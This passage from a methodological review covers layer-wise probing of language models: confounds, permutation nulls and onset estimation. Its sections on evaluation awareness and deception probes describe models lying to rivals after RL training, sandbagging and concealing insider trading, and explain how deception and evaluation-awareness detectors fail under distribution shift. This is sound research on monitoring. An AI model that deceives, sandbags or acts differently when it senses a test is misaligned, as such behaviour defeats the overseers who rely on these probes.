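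A probe's lead over the text baseline can also grow on harder data. *Structured but Silent* (2026) probed four models for the capabilities that a user's request calls for. On ordinary requests, the probe on Llama-3.1-8B got all three parts of the label right 94.0% of the time, against 86.0% for the best text baseline. On 220 requests with misleading wording, the scores were 60.5% and 38.6%. The probe lost about a third of its accuracy, so it had relied partly on wording, but its lead grew from 8 points to 22. That wider lead is much better evidence than the 94.0% score that the activations hold something beyond surface cues.

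### Evaluation awareness with format and context crossed

Evaluation awareness is hard to separate from format, because most evaluation prompts are exam-style questions and most prompts from ordinary use, or deployment, are chat messages. The random-direction control that Heidari and colleagues used cannot rule out this confound. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, tested for it in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by building a crossed dataset, which contains every combination of context and format.

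One probe was trained the usual way, only on benchmark questions and chat messages. The other was trained on all four combinations, so that format no longer predicted the label. The table shows the share of each set that each probe classified as "evaluation" at layer 24.

| Prompts | Context | Format | Usual probe | Decorrelated probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions from three benchmarks (MMLU, ARC and GSM8K) | Evaluation | Benchmark | 98.8% | 98.5% |
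| Opening lines from MuTual, a dialogue benchmark | Evaluation | Free-form | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| User messages from ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations | Deployment | Free-form | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ShareGPT messages rewritten as benchmark questions | Deployment | Benchmark | 94.5% | 7.2% |

Averaged over the four sets, the usual probe's answers match the context 51% of the time and the format 98% of the time, so the probe mainly detects benchmark formatting.

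Devbunova ruled out several simpler explanations. The benchmark questions had a median length of 248 characters, against 113 for the ShareGPT messages, so Devbunova sampled ShareGPT messages of matching length, which left 1,076 prompts in each set. When chat messages were rewritten in a formal academic tone without a benchmark layout, the probe still classified nearly all of them as deployment, so the layout mattered rather than the formality. In the first version of the reformatted messages, the rewriting model had sometimes filled in answers, and the probe classified 55% to 70% of the multiple-choice rewrites as evaluation. Removing the answers raised this to about 94%, so their presence had lowered the measured effect.

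Both probes behaved almost identically at every depth Devbunova tested.

| Layer | Benchmark questions called evaluation, usual probe | Reformatted chat called evaluation, usual probe | Reformatted chat called evaluation, decorrelated probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 99.8% | 94.3% | 7.2% |
| 16 | 99.5% | 94.3% | 4.8% |
| 24 | 98.8% | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| 30 | 99.2% | 94.6% | 7.2% |
| 31 | 99.1% | 94.6% | 6.0% |

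A researcher with only the usual data would have seen a layer curve close to 100% throughout, with no sign that the probe was following format. Choosing a different layer would not have helped, because the probe made the same error at every layer tested. Devbunova did not test the first eight layers, so it is still unknown where the format becomes readable.

The decorrelated probe's success is harder to interpret because both deployment sets come from ShareGPT and neither evaluation set does. A probe that recognized the topics of ShareGPT messages could have produced the same results. The MuTual prompts make this explanation more plausible. They are single opening lines of dialogues, with little to suggest a test, yet the probe classified all of them as evaluation. DeepSeek-V3 also wrote all the reformatted messages and none of the real benchmark questions, so its style identified the deployment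 examples among prompts in benchmark format. The probe classified none of the 920 prompts from the safety benchmarks AdvBench and HarmBench as evaluation. These prompts were not used in training and may look like real harmful requests, but the result does not support the idea that the probe detects tests in general.

Devbunova used linear probes on one model and concluded that probes trained on the usual data cannot isolate evaluation awareness. Devbunova does not claim that models lack it.

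Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, gave Devbunova's prompts to other models and scored the models' own judgments instead of probes. The best AUROC in 32 runs was 0.622. The instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B scored 0.508, compared with 0.676 on ordinary chat transcripts. In a different test, they trained probes on the original prompts of another dataset. The probes kept an AUROC of at least 0.98 on reworded versions of held-out prompts, even though the rewording lowered Gemma's own accuracy from 57.5% to 33.8%. This is evidence of an internal signal that survives changes in wording. However, the rewording preserved each prompt's meaning, so any topic that was correlated with the label beforehand was still correlated with it afterward.

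### Deception probes on new datasets

Testing a probe on another dataset takes less work than building a crossed dataset, and it often exposes cues because they tend to differ between sources. Researchers have used this check extensively on deception probes.

In 2025, Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, reported strong transfer for a probe on Llama-3.3-70B. According to *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026), the training data paired each simple factual statement with two instructions, one to pretend to be an honest person and one to pretend to be a deceptive person. The statement's words therefore could not reveal the label. The probe also ignored the last five tokens, so that it could not rely on whether the statement turned out to be true. AUROC was between 0.96 and 0.999 on responses to other scenarios, such as concealing insider trading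 and deliberately failing a test (sandbagging).

A text-only baseline wouldn't help much on this training data, because a classifier that sees the instruction can always read the label from it. Transfer is therefore a more informative test, and Apollo's probe passed it on a large model.

A 2026 replication reproduced Apollo's published values exactly from the released scores, then trained new probes on five models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. Each probe was trained on one of three Apollo datasets, covering role-play, insider trading and sandbagging. On held-out examples from the same dataset, the average AUROC was between 0.88 and 0.91, depending on the model. Across 30 tests on a dataset the probe wasn't trained on, the average was 0.468.

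That average looks like chance, but it includes large reversals. Probes trained on role-play had AUROCs between 0.157 and 0.273 on sandbagging in all five models, so they consistently ranked deceptive answers as more honest than honest ones. Reversing their scores would give AUROCs of about 0.73 to 0.84, but knowing when to reverse them requires labels from the new dataset. The role-play data contains free-form dialogue and the sandbagging data contains multiple-choice answers, so the difference in format may explain the reversal. Probes trained and tested on sandbagging were near-perfect even in the smallest model, which also suggests a shortcut.

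The replication does not refute Apollo's result, because it trained its probes on the deception datasets instead of the paired instructions and ran the small models on responses written by the 70-billion-parameter model. A deception probe on the small models' activations can detect features of that text, but there is no deception by the small models for it to detect.

Natarajan and colleagues stayed closer to Apollo's method. They trained on the same pair of instructions and tested on responses written by Gemma-2-9B, the model they studied. The average AUROC over ten deception datasets was 0.689. Results ranged from 0.984, where a prompt told the model to lie, to 0.374 on a set of known facts that the model had an incentive to misstate. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) likewise reports that, in Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters, scores were above 0.96 on clean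 data but collapsed on shifted data.

Choosing another layer would not have helped much. When Natarajan and colleagues varied the setup of 2,000 probes, the wording of the honest and deceptive instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variance in performance, while the choice of layer (20, 25 or 31) accounted for 2.7%. Using the best instruction for each dataset raised the average AUROC to 0.797, but they chose those instructions after seeing the results, so 0.797 is an upper limit.

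A probe can transfer poorly even when the activations contain the information. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026), a probe scored 0.874, 0.706 and 0.606 on three new datasets, while probes trained on those datasets scored 0.936, 0.950 and 0.869. The paper concludes that the original probe had found a direction that did not generalize. The directions that probe weighted most heavily appeared to encode surface features of the training source. This explanation is reasonable, but the probes trained on the new datasets could also have used cues, so their scores don't reliably measure how much information about deception is available.

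In a better test set, the label can't be determined from the transcript alone. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) used three sets in which a statement counts as a lie if it contradicts the model's answers to separate, neutral questions. "I don't know" is then a lie if the model knows the answer and honest if it doesn't.

### When truth and the prescribed answer coincide

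Some cues match the label so exactly that no analysis of the training data can reveal them. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) demonstrated this with truth probes in a game where the system prompt states a secret bit. The model should report the bit truthfully to an ally and report the opposite to a rival.

Researchers often train truth probes on examples where the model is supposed to answer truthfully, which here means conversations with allies. But in those conversations, the true bit and the prescribed answer are always the same. A probe trained on one label is identical to a probe trained on the other, and Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing. With rivals the two labels are opposites, so any such probe satisfies

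AUROC for truth + AUROC for the prescribed answer = 1.

A truth probe that scores 0.1 on rivals therefore scores 0.9 as a probe for the prescribed answer. A researcher who looks only at the 0.1 might conclude that the model has hidden or lost the truth.

Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B by reinforcement learning until it lied to rivals every time. At the final layer, a probe trained only on conversations with allies had an AUROC of 0.006 when detecting the truth in conversations with rivals. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same activations, so the truth could still be read from them. The game assigned random letters to 0 and 1 in every conversation, so neither probe could succeed by detecting which letter came next.

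Aliasing can also make truth falsely appear to emerge and then be suppressed in later layers. In every model where the ally-trained probe reversed, it had scored 1.000 on rivals at some earlier layer. In the trained Gemma model, the probe trained on both groups reached 1.000 by layer 4 and stayed there through the last layer, so the ally-trained probe's late collapse came from what that probe measured.

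High accuracy on ordinary validation data can't establish whether a probe detects the concept or only its cues. Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B several versions of the instruction to deceive rivals. For one version, a newly trained probe and a probe from another version both classified every held-out ally conversation correctly, but on rival conversations the new probe scored 0.080 and the other scored 0.986.

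The remedy requires labeled examples of deception, which developers may not have for a model they have not yet caught lying. The probe trained on both groups had about twice as much data, so the experiment doesn't show how much of its improvement came from separating the labels. And since the prompt stated the bit, the probe may have detected a copy of the input. In a harder version, an instructed Gemma-2-9B had to work out the bit by comparing two quantities. The probe stayed at chance through layer 16 and then reached 1.000. Copying is therefore an unlikely explanation in that version, although that model lied to rivals less consistently.

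Paired instructions like Apollo's raise a related problem because the training label records which instruction the model received, not whether it lied. If a model lies 5% of the time under the honest instruction and 90% of the time under the deceptive one, the label correctly indicates whether it lied in 92.5% of a balanced dataset. Jayabahu also inserted responses that gave no value for the bit and therefore could not be lies. Probes still distinguished the two instructions, so a probe that detects an instruction to deceive is not necessarily detecting deception.

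### Building a crossed dataset

A crossed dataset removes the correlation between a concept and its cues before training, but each step in building one can introduce a new cue or change the concept.

1. **List the cues.** Train a text-only classifier on the existing data and look at the words with the largest weights. Record the source, author, length and layout of each prompt as well. The list will still miss any cue that nobody thinks of and that word counts cannot detect.

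2. **Fill every combination of concept and cue about equally.** If the four sets in a design like Devbunova's had 1,000, 200, 1,000 and 200 prompts, in the order of the table, format alone would predict 83% of the labels. Crossing the concept with five two-way cues would take 64 combinations, so it is usually better to cross the strongest one or two and hold the rest constant. Some combinations rarely occur naturally, and a substitute such as the MuTual lines may not be an example of the concept at all.

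3. **Treat both classes alike.** Take them from the same sources and put both through the same rewriting model, or its style will mark one of them. Close pairs help too. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) compared each attack hidden in a tool's output with a clean twin. Twins can still differ in length, or in an abrupt change of subject where the attack begins, so the study also tested harmless text that resembled an attack.

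4. **Check the labels again after rewriting.** Ask people who don't know the intended labels to sort a sample. Substituting words may leave a prompt harmful or make it nonsensical, and a chat message rewritten as a multiple-choice question may have become a real test question. If 7% of the reformatted messages had changed in this way, a perfect probe would make about as many apparent errors as Devbunova's decorrelated one.

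5. **Run the text-only baseline on the new data.** A high score may reveal a leftover cue, but some concepts really do depend on particular words, and no dataset can remove those words without removing the concept. Deleting every prompt that the classifier gets right is a poor solution, because it leaves a test set chosen to defeat that classifier.

6. **Split by prompt and by source.** Keep all versions of a prompt on the same side of the split, then hold out each source in turn. This requires at least two sources for every combination. With only one, holding it out removes the combination from training and may restore the confound.

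7. **Plot every combination separately at every layer.** The usual probe's average of 51% in Devbunova's experiment would look like chance, although the probe was following format almost perfectly. For an emergence claim, the most informative curves come from the combinations in which the cue points to the wrong label. If those curves rise several layers after the curve on ordinary data, the ordinary curve puts the concept too early.

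## Testing whether the layer curve has a sudden rise

Varying a concept independently of its cues can show that a probe detects the concept. Claiming that the concept emerges at a certain layer also requires a separate test of the layer curve's shape, because the probe may detect the concept even if the reported jump comes from the researcher's choice of measurement scale.

### Steady growth that looks like a jump

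Suppose that the separation between harmful and harmless prompts doubles at each of seven layers. Separation is the distance between the class means in standard deviations, the d′ that Cao and colleagues measured. If the scores in each class follow a normal distribution with the same spread, and the cutoff lies halfway between the means, then

accuracy = Φ(d′ / 2).

The last column of the table gives the log-loss, the average code length per label (1 bit for a useless probe).

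| Layer | Separation | Accuracy | AUROC | Log-loss (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.52 | 0.54 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.99 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.96 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| 5 | 2 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.51 |
| 6 | 4 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.09 |
| 7 | 8 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.0001 |

Separation doubles at every layer, but accuracy climbs from 0.60 to 0.98 in three layers, which looks like a phase change. Accuracy changes little during the early doublings, because it starts near its floor of 0.5, or during the last one, because it is already near its ceiling.

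Log-loss has no such ceiling, so it still distinguishes layer 6 from layer 7, but on a linear axis most of its fall comes between layers 4 and 6. Separation makes more than half of its total gain in the last layer on a linear axis, and forms a straight line only on a logarithmic one. Stretching the vertical axis can straighten any curve that rises at every layer, so "sudden" means little unless the researcher specifies a scale. A linear scale for separation is a natural choice if each layer adds a similar amount to the residual stream along the concept's direction, and a logarithmic scale is natural if each layer amplifies what is already there.

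A curve that stays flat, rises between two layers and then stays flat again looks abrupt on every scale, because stretching the axis can't tilt the flat parts. A curve doesn't qualify if it is flat only because accuracy has hit its floor or ceiling, so researchers should plot held-out separation and log-loss beside accuracy. Small separations are hard to measure, however. With 200 test prompts per class, the standard error of d′ is about 0.1, so the first two layers in the table would be hard to tell apart.

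Plotting the margin over the null addresses a different problem by subtracting any rise that the null shares. The jump that Zhou and colleagues found after the first layer would look abrupt on any scale, but an untrained network should show part of it too. A text-only baseline would not remove that part, because it is the same at every layer.

Researchers who study how abilities change with model size and training disagree on the same question. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) argues that if a model has a continuous score Z and a benchmark reports only how often Z exceeds a threshold τ, the reported value P(Z > τ) can change sharply while the distribution of Z changes smoothly. In 2023, Schaeffer and colleagues used this argument to explain "emergent abilities" as products of the metric. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, this explains some reported cases but not all.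 For example, *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) rescored intermediate checkpoints on two exam benchmarks using the probability of the right answer and the Brier score, a measure of squared error. Performance still began to improve only once the pretraining loss had fallen below a certain level. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes sharp transitions in factual learning, across model sizes and mixtures of training data, that also appear in validation loss.

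None of these results concerns depth, but they suggest that researchers who see a steep curve should test whether it is a scale artifact rather than assume that it is.

### Concept depth

In *Exploring Concept Depth*, Jin, Yu and colleagues (2024) trained probes at every layer of nine models from the Gemma, LLaMA and Qwen families, using nine datasets of facts, emotions and reasoning. They defined a "jumping point" as the first layer whose probe accuracy is at least 1.1 times that of the layer before, expressed as a fraction of the model's depth. They concluded that on four datasets, including one of true and false statements about cities, the models "suddenly understand the tasks at intermediate layers".

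The rule finds a jumping point in the doubling example at layer 4, where accuracy rises from 0.60 to 0.69. It also requires a larger gain when accuracy is already high. A rise of six points is enough at an accuracy of 0.60, but at 0.90 it takes nine, and a curve that starts above 0.91 can never have a jumping point. The rule therefore can't distinguish a sudden rise from steady growth that passes through the steep part of the accuracy scale.

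Jin and colleagues' second measure, the "converging point", is meant to mark where accuracy levels off. As printed, the formula selects the last layer at which accuracy changes by less than 3%, which is the final layer of any curve that ends flat. They report early converging points for several datasets, so they presumably used a different rule.

Their broader claim is that models grasp simple concepts in shallow layers and complex ones in deeper layers. This is partly circular, because they classified a dataset as easy if probes did well on it at an early or middle depth. As an independent check, they asked three models the questions directly. The models averaged 65% and 66% on two of the "easy" datasets, CommonClaim and Sarcasm, but 70% and 71% on two of the "complex" ones. The curves show that probes need deeper layers for some datasets than for others, but complexity may not be the reason.

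### One shuffle for all the layers

Before asking whether a curve jumps, a researcher needs to know which layers are above chance at all. With 32 independent layers, each tested at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive is 81% (1 − 0.95³²). If all 32 layers had identical activations, it would be 5%, because there would be only one test. Real layers fall in between. If they behave like five independent tests, the chance is 23%, and for ten it is 40%. Nobody knows the right number in advance, but keeping the highest score from each shuffle, as when reporting the best layer, accounts for it:

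1. Score a probe at every layer with the real labels.
2. Draw one permutation of the labels, train new probes with it at every layer, and keep only the highest score.
3. Repeat step 2 with new permutations.
4. For each layer, count the highest scores that equal or exceed that layer's real score, and turn the count into a p-value with the same formula as for a single layer.

This method, called the maximum statistic, has long been standard in brain imaging. If a shuffled score at any layer exceeds a given value, the highest shuffled score does too. So if the cutoff is the 95th percentile of the highest scores, only 5% of shuffles will have a score above it at any layer.

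Using the same permutation at every layer keeps the layers' errors correlated, as they are with the real labels. Separate permutations would make the errors independent and the cutoff too high. With 100 test prompts per class, the cutoff is an AUROC of about 0.57 for a single layer and 0.62 for the best of 32 independent layers. The cutoff for the best of 32 correlated layers lies between the two.

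The usual alternative, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. It is valid for correlated layers but stricter than necessary. *Temporally delayed linear modelling (TDLM) measures replay in both animals and humans* recommends the maximum statistic for this reason when neuroscientists search many time lags for a pattern. Bonferroni also needs more shuffles. With 32 layers, it requires a p-value of 0.05/32 or lower, which takes at least 639 shuffles. The maximum statistic requires a p-value of only 0.05, which is possible with 19.

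The maximum is a fair summary only if scores at different layers are comparable. *Permutation inference for the general linear model* (Winkler, Ridgway and colleagues, 2014) makes this point about brain images, where correction requires a statistic with the same null distribution at every location. If shuffled AUROCs have a standard deviation of 0.04 at most layers but 0.08 at one, that layer will supply most of the maxima and may hide a real effect elsewhere. Subtracting each layer's null mean from its real and shuffled scores, then dividing by its null standard deviation, largely solves this.

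The maximum also has to cover everything the researcher searched. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* shows why, using 300 film-review sentences and a BERT model with random weights. It correlated sentiment with every principal component at every layer and marked the combinations where p < 0.05. The resulting map shows scattered "significant" cells, which, according to the paper, would probably not survive correction. Correcting only for the number of layers would have been too weak, because the search also covered components.

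### The largest step between layers

Passing this test shows that some layers are above chance, which is equally true of a gradual curve. It is tempting to call the first layer that passes the point of emergence, but if layer 9 passes and layer 8 narrowly fails, the two may hardly differ. The researcher can test the jump itself by replacing the highest score with the largest step,

J = max [s(ℓ + 1) − s(ℓ)],

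where s(ℓ) is the score at layer ℓ, and comparing it with the largest step from each shuffle.

Correlation between layers makes this test more sensitive, because errors that two layers share cancel when one score is subtracted from the other. If each AUROC has a standard deviation of 0.041 and errors at adjacent layers correlate at 0.9, their difference has a standard deviation of 0.018. The largest of 31 such steps would average about 0.04 by chance.

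But shuffled labels produce flat curves, so this comparison shows only that a step is too large for a flat curve. With enough prompts, the doubling example would pass easily. A claim of abruptness needs a null that rises smoothly:

1. Choose a scale and a simple smooth curve in advance, such as a straight line through the logarithm of separation.
2. Fit the curve to the real results and record the largest amount by which any step exceeds the fitted step.
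3. Resample the prompts many times and train new probes at every layer each time. Subtract the average resampled curve from each one, which leaves only noise, with its correlation between layers intact.
4. Add each noise curve to the fitted smooth curve, fit again, and record the largest excess.
5. Rank the real excess among these values to get a p-value, as with shuffles.

In the doubling example, the logarithm of separation rises by the same amount at every step, so the excess is zero and the apparent transition disappears. The result depends on which smooth curve is used. If it is a straight line, a gentle bend will count as a sudden rise, while a very flexible curve will fit a real jump and hide it, so researchers should report results for at least two curves. The logarithm is also undefined at layers where the estimated separation is zero or negative, so those layers need the ordinary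 scale.

### How certain the onset layer is

The onset layer is an estimate and needs an interval, though papers usually report only a single layer. To get the interval, the researcher can resample the prompts with replacement, train new probes at all layers with a new random seed, and record the first layer that meets the criterion. After 1,000 repetitions, the interval is the middle 95% of the recorded layers. The researcher should resample the training and test prompts separately, so that copies of a prompt don't end up on both sides of the split, and should resample related prompts as a group. If some repetitions never meet the criterion, the paper should report how many.

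In the doubling example, suppose the criterion is 70% accuracy on 200 test prompts. Layer 4 has a true accuracy of 69%, so it will reach 70% in about two out of five repetitions. In nearly all the others, the onset will be layer 5, so the interval covers both layers.

That interval reflects only sampling error. Changing the criterion can move the onset further, even when the curve stays the same:

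| Criterion | Onset in the doubling example |
|---|---|
| Accuracy 1.1 times that of the previous layer | Layer 4 |
| Accuracy of at least 70% | Layer 5 |
| Accuracy of at least 90% | Layer 6 |
| Significant with 25 test prompts per class | Layer 4 |
| Significant with 100 test prompts per class | Layer 3 |
| Significant with 400 test prompts per class | Layer 2 |

The last three rows come from the t-statistic for n prompts per class, t = d′√(n/2), which must exceed about 2 for significance. With more prompts, a smaller separation becomes significant, so the onset moves toward the input. FieldTrip's *How can I determine the onset of an effect?*, a help page for software that analyzes brain recordings, warns that an onset found this way is always too late, by an amount that depends on how much data the researcher has. It recommends a significance threshold only for finding the earliest point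 at which an effect is detectable. To find the onset of an effect already known to exist, it suggests modeling the rise, for example by fitting a line and finding where the line crosses zero. In the doubling example, the separation never crosses zero, so the curve has no true onset, and any layer reported as the onset depends on the chosen threshold.

Regularization can create a rise by itself. In one small OLMo model, the typical activation size grows about eightfold from early to late layers. With activations one eighth the size, a probe needs weights eight times as large to give the same output, so a penalty on squared weights is 64 times as large. The same penalty setting is therefore much stricter in early layers, which may make a concept seem to appear later than it does. Training every probe for the same small number of steps can have a similar effect. Standardizing the activations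 at each layer, or choosing the penalty separately for each layer on inner training data, removes most of this bias.

The onset also depends on token position. At the embedding layer, a probe may fail to read a concept from the last token of a chat template but succeed with an average over all tokens. Two onsets are comparable only if they come from the same position.

### Did BERT rediscover the language pipeline?

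The best-documented dispute about what happens at which layer concerns BERT. Older language software often worked in stages, first tagging parts of speech, then parsing the sentence, then working out its meaning. Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019), in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, reported that BERT's layers follow the same order. (NLP stands for natural language processing.)

They probed the 24-layer version of BERT on eight tasks, using two measures. For the first, a probe received a weighted mixture of all the layers and learned the weights, whose average position they called the center of gravity. For the second, they trained a series of probes, each with access to one more layer than the last, and recorded the gain Δ(ℓ) from adding layer ℓ. The "expected layer" is then

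Σ ℓ · Δ(ℓ) / Σ Δ(ℓ).

Parts of speech came earliest, followed by phrases, grammatical dependencies, semantic roles (who did what to whom) and coreference (which expressions refer to the same thing). Tenney and colleagues called the work exploratory and noted that individual sentences often did not follow this order. In a sentence about a player who "smoked toronto in the playoffs", the probes first labeled Toronto a city and changed the label to a sports team only after identifying Toronto as the target of the action.

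An average layer can obscure the shape of the curve. If a task gains eight points at layer 1, two at layer 21 and none elsewhere, its expected layer is 5, where the score doesn't change. Most of the gains in BERT came early. Tenney and colleagues attributed this to examples that a probe can guess from shallow cues, and found that information about semantic relations was spread across almost the whole network.

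Niu, Lu and Penn (2022), in *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?*, statistically tested the claimed pipeline order. The expected layer correlated strongly with that order (0.93), but the center of gravity did not (0.32, p = 0.44). How evenly a task's gains were spread over the layers also correlated strongly with the order (0.87 in absolute value), so the late tasks may have a high expected layer because their gains are more spread out, not because their processing starts later. The largest gain came within the first four layers in all eight tasks, and at the first layer in six of them. Niu and colleagues judged the evidence for a pipeline inconclusive, because it fits equally well with all kinds of linguistic information running through the layers in parallel.

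They also examined a similar claim, made by Jawahar and colleagues in 2019, that BERT holds surface information in its lower layers, syntax in the middle and meaning at the top. The best layer for each of ten tasks had a rank correlation of 0.60 with this order, but only 0.27 without the two surface tasks. The best layer was also uncertain. For example, accuracy at recognizing a sentence's tense differed by 0.3 points between layers 6 and 11 of the 12-layer model.

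Niu and colleagues measured how stable such results are by building a probe that learns which layers and tokens to use for each sentence. They trained it with 20 random seeds for 30 rounds each. The rank correlation was 0.50 with the surface tasks and 0.13 without them. They count each round as a separate result, giving 600 per task, which overstates the evidence because rounds of the same run are not independent. Still, the layers the probe relied on varied with the sentence, the seed and the length of training. On a task of detecting swapped words, the layer it relied on most had a standard deviation across sentences of 2.2 layers with one seed and 0.8 with another. The token it relied on most was much more consistent.

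The choice of examples can also change the order. Slobodkin, Choshen and Abend (2021), in *Mediators in Determining what Processing BERT Performs First*, grouped examples by context length, the number of tokens a prediction has to span. Within every range of lengths they compared, grammatical dependencies had a lower expected layer than named entities. But when the dependency examples spanned at least nine tokens and the entity examples three to five, the order reversed. By changing the mix of lengths, they could obtain 196 different rankings of seven tasks. They recommend comparing tasks within each range of lengths, or giving both tasks the same mix. A safety researcher who claims that models recognize harm before deception should do the same, because deceptive prompts may be longer.

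Later work supports some of the original pattern. *What's so special about BERT's layers?* (2020) found roughly the same order in a Dutch model and a multilingual one, although its closer analysis of parts of speech cast doubt on a strict sequence of stages. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) removed linguistic information from one layer at a time and measured how much BERT's word predictions suffered. Removing information about broad parts of speech hurt predictions most at layer 11, even though ordinary probes could read it with over 80% accuracy at every layer. The layer that stood out depended on the measure, as it did with ELMo, where accuracy and selectivity favored different layers. It is reasonable to conclude that surface features are easiest to read in the lower layers, and that the evidence for a finer sequence above them is weak.

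### When accuracy reaches its ceiling

A flat layer curve can mislead too, if accuracy is close to 100% throughout. In June 2026, Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, proposed measuring how much noise it takes to break a probe. The study trained probes on pairs such as "She betrayed the woman" and "She greeted the woman", then added random noise to every dimension of the test activations. The critical noise is the smallest tested level that brings accuracy below 60%:

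σ* = min {σ : accuracy with noise of standard deviation σ < 0.6}.

A layer with low critical noise is called "fragile". In OLMo-2 1B, a model with 16 layers, probe accuracy averaged about 95% from training step 4,000 onward and was high at every layer. Critical noise still differed greatly between layers, averaging 3 in the early layers and 44 in the late ones at step 10,000.

This looks like evidence that the moral distinction becomes far more robust with depth, but most of it is another scale artifact. Let g be the gap between the class means along the probe's direction and s the standard deviation within each class. Noise raises the standard deviation to √(s² + σ²), and accuracy falls to 60% when the gap is about 0.51 of these new standard deviations, so

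σ* = √[(g / 0.51)² − s²].

For g = 4 and s = 1, σ* is about 7.8. Multiplying all the activations by eight raises σ* to about 62 but doesn't change accuracy or separation. OLMo-2's activations grow about eightfold with depth, so the same amount of noise disturbs the early layers much more than the late ones.

Reblitz-Richardson identified this problem and repeated the test after scaling every layer's activations to the same typical size. The ratio between late and early layers fell to about 2, and at eight of the 37 checkpoints the layers no longer ranked late, middle, early from most to least robust. Reblitz-Richardson does not claim that the remaining difference is real, because equal noise in every dimension still affects layers differently if their activations vary along different numbers of dimensions. Adjacent noise levels in the test also differed by about a factor of three, so a twofold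 difference is smaller than one step between levels.

Comparisons within a layer are safer, but activation size can still distort them. The study fine-tuned three copies of the model, one on fables, one on repeated statements such as "Stealing is wrong", and one on text by Darwin. Probe accuracy was almost the same in all three (74% or 75%), but the copy trained on repeated statements was more fragile. Its activations were also about 10% smaller. Correcting for this removed about two thirds of the difference in fragility, and the confidence interval for the difference between this copy and the fables copy only just excluded zero. Critical noise can reveal differences that don't show up in accuracy, but held-out separation serves much the same purpose and doesn't depend on activation size.

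### Depth and training time

The OLMo-2 results also show that a distinction can appear early and fast in training without emerging at any particular depth in the trained model. Averaged over layers, accuracy on the moral pairs rose from 59% at step 0 to 73% at step 1,000 and 94% at step 4,000, by which point it was high at every layer.

Reblitz-Richardson calls the rise step-like, completed within a single interval of 1,000 steps, but by these figures it took at least two intervals. Accuracy on a harder set of pairs, where the moral difference depends on how words combine, passed 70% around step 5,000, ranging from step 4,000 to step 7,000 across four random seeds. Across the study's four datasets, the order of onset also matched how well a word-counting classifier could do, so the onset times may mainly reflect how easily the labels can be predicted from vocabulary alone. Better evidence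 for the harder pairs comes from sentence types the probe had not trained on, where it scored 85%, compared with 60% for word counts.

For the harder pairs, the study reports position in the network separately from timing in training. Once the distinction was readable, it remained easiest to read in layers 8 to 10 for the rest of the steps studied. *Tracking the emergence of linguistic structure in self-supervised models learning from speech* (2026) likewise followed nine levels of linguistic structure across layers and checkpoints. It found that syntax consistently emerges last during training, which does not by itself show which layer holds syntax.

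A flat curve over training can hide change just as a flat layer curve can. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, compared two OLMo checkpoints that both solved 3.5% of a set of arithmetic problems. After the same reinforcement learning, the best run from one reached 8.5% and the best run from the other 55%.

Researchers who have probe scores across both layers and training checkpoints should state which axis a claim refers to, and plot layer curves at several checkpoints and training curves at several layers. Searching both axes for the largest upward step also increases the number of comparisons. With 16 layers and 37 checkpoints there are 592 scores, so researchers should record the largest upward step in the whole grid for each shuffle.

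## How often published safety claims survive the controls

No published audit appears to have measured how often safety claims based on layer curves survive null baselines. Related work shows why an accurate count is difficult.

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) argues that interpretability researchers often present correlations as evidence of cause and effect. But a claim that goes further than its evidence may still be true, so counting such claims would not show how many survive the controls.

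The rate of controlled testing also depends on whether claims or reports are counted. *The novelty exposed* (2026) examined 40 technical reports that accompanied open-weight language models. In 28 of them, the developers made a total of 73 novelty claims. They ran controlled tests of 19 claims (26%). Eleven of the 28 reports (39%) included at least one controlled test, but only four (14%) included one for every claim. One report contained nine of the 27 claims from 2025, and none of those nine had a controlled test. Identifying the claims was also unreliable. When two language models coded every report with the same instructions, 51 claims appeared on both lists and 53 appeared on only one.

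*Beyond Correctness* (2026) audited 25 published comparisons in which researchers removed semantic information to see whether it mattered. For one type of claim, one control met all three of the audit's requirements, 11 failed at least one, and six, counted separately, were described too vaguely to judge. According to the paper, these counts do not estimate how common bad controls are.

Reanalyzing the original data is more convincing than coding a paper's text. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) reanalyzes data from two studies of evaluation awareness, one by Chaudhary and colleagues and one by Manek, who had reported that the depth of the best layer shifts with model size. One published claim survived the reanalysis and one did not. A direction built to carry no information about evaluation also reproduced a substantial part of each study's scores. Noël could recheck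 these studies only because their scores and directions were public, which is not the case for most work of this kind. We cannot estimate a survival rate from two studies selected this way.

### The safety layers

One depth claim has become a method that other researchers use. Li, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models*, argue that a small block of consecutive layers in the middle of a chat model is crucial for telling malicious prompts from normal ones. They fed four models pairs of prompts, either two normal prompts or one normal and one malicious, and measured the cosine similarity between the two last-token activations at each layer. The similarity curves for the two kinds of pairs separated clearly in the middle layers.

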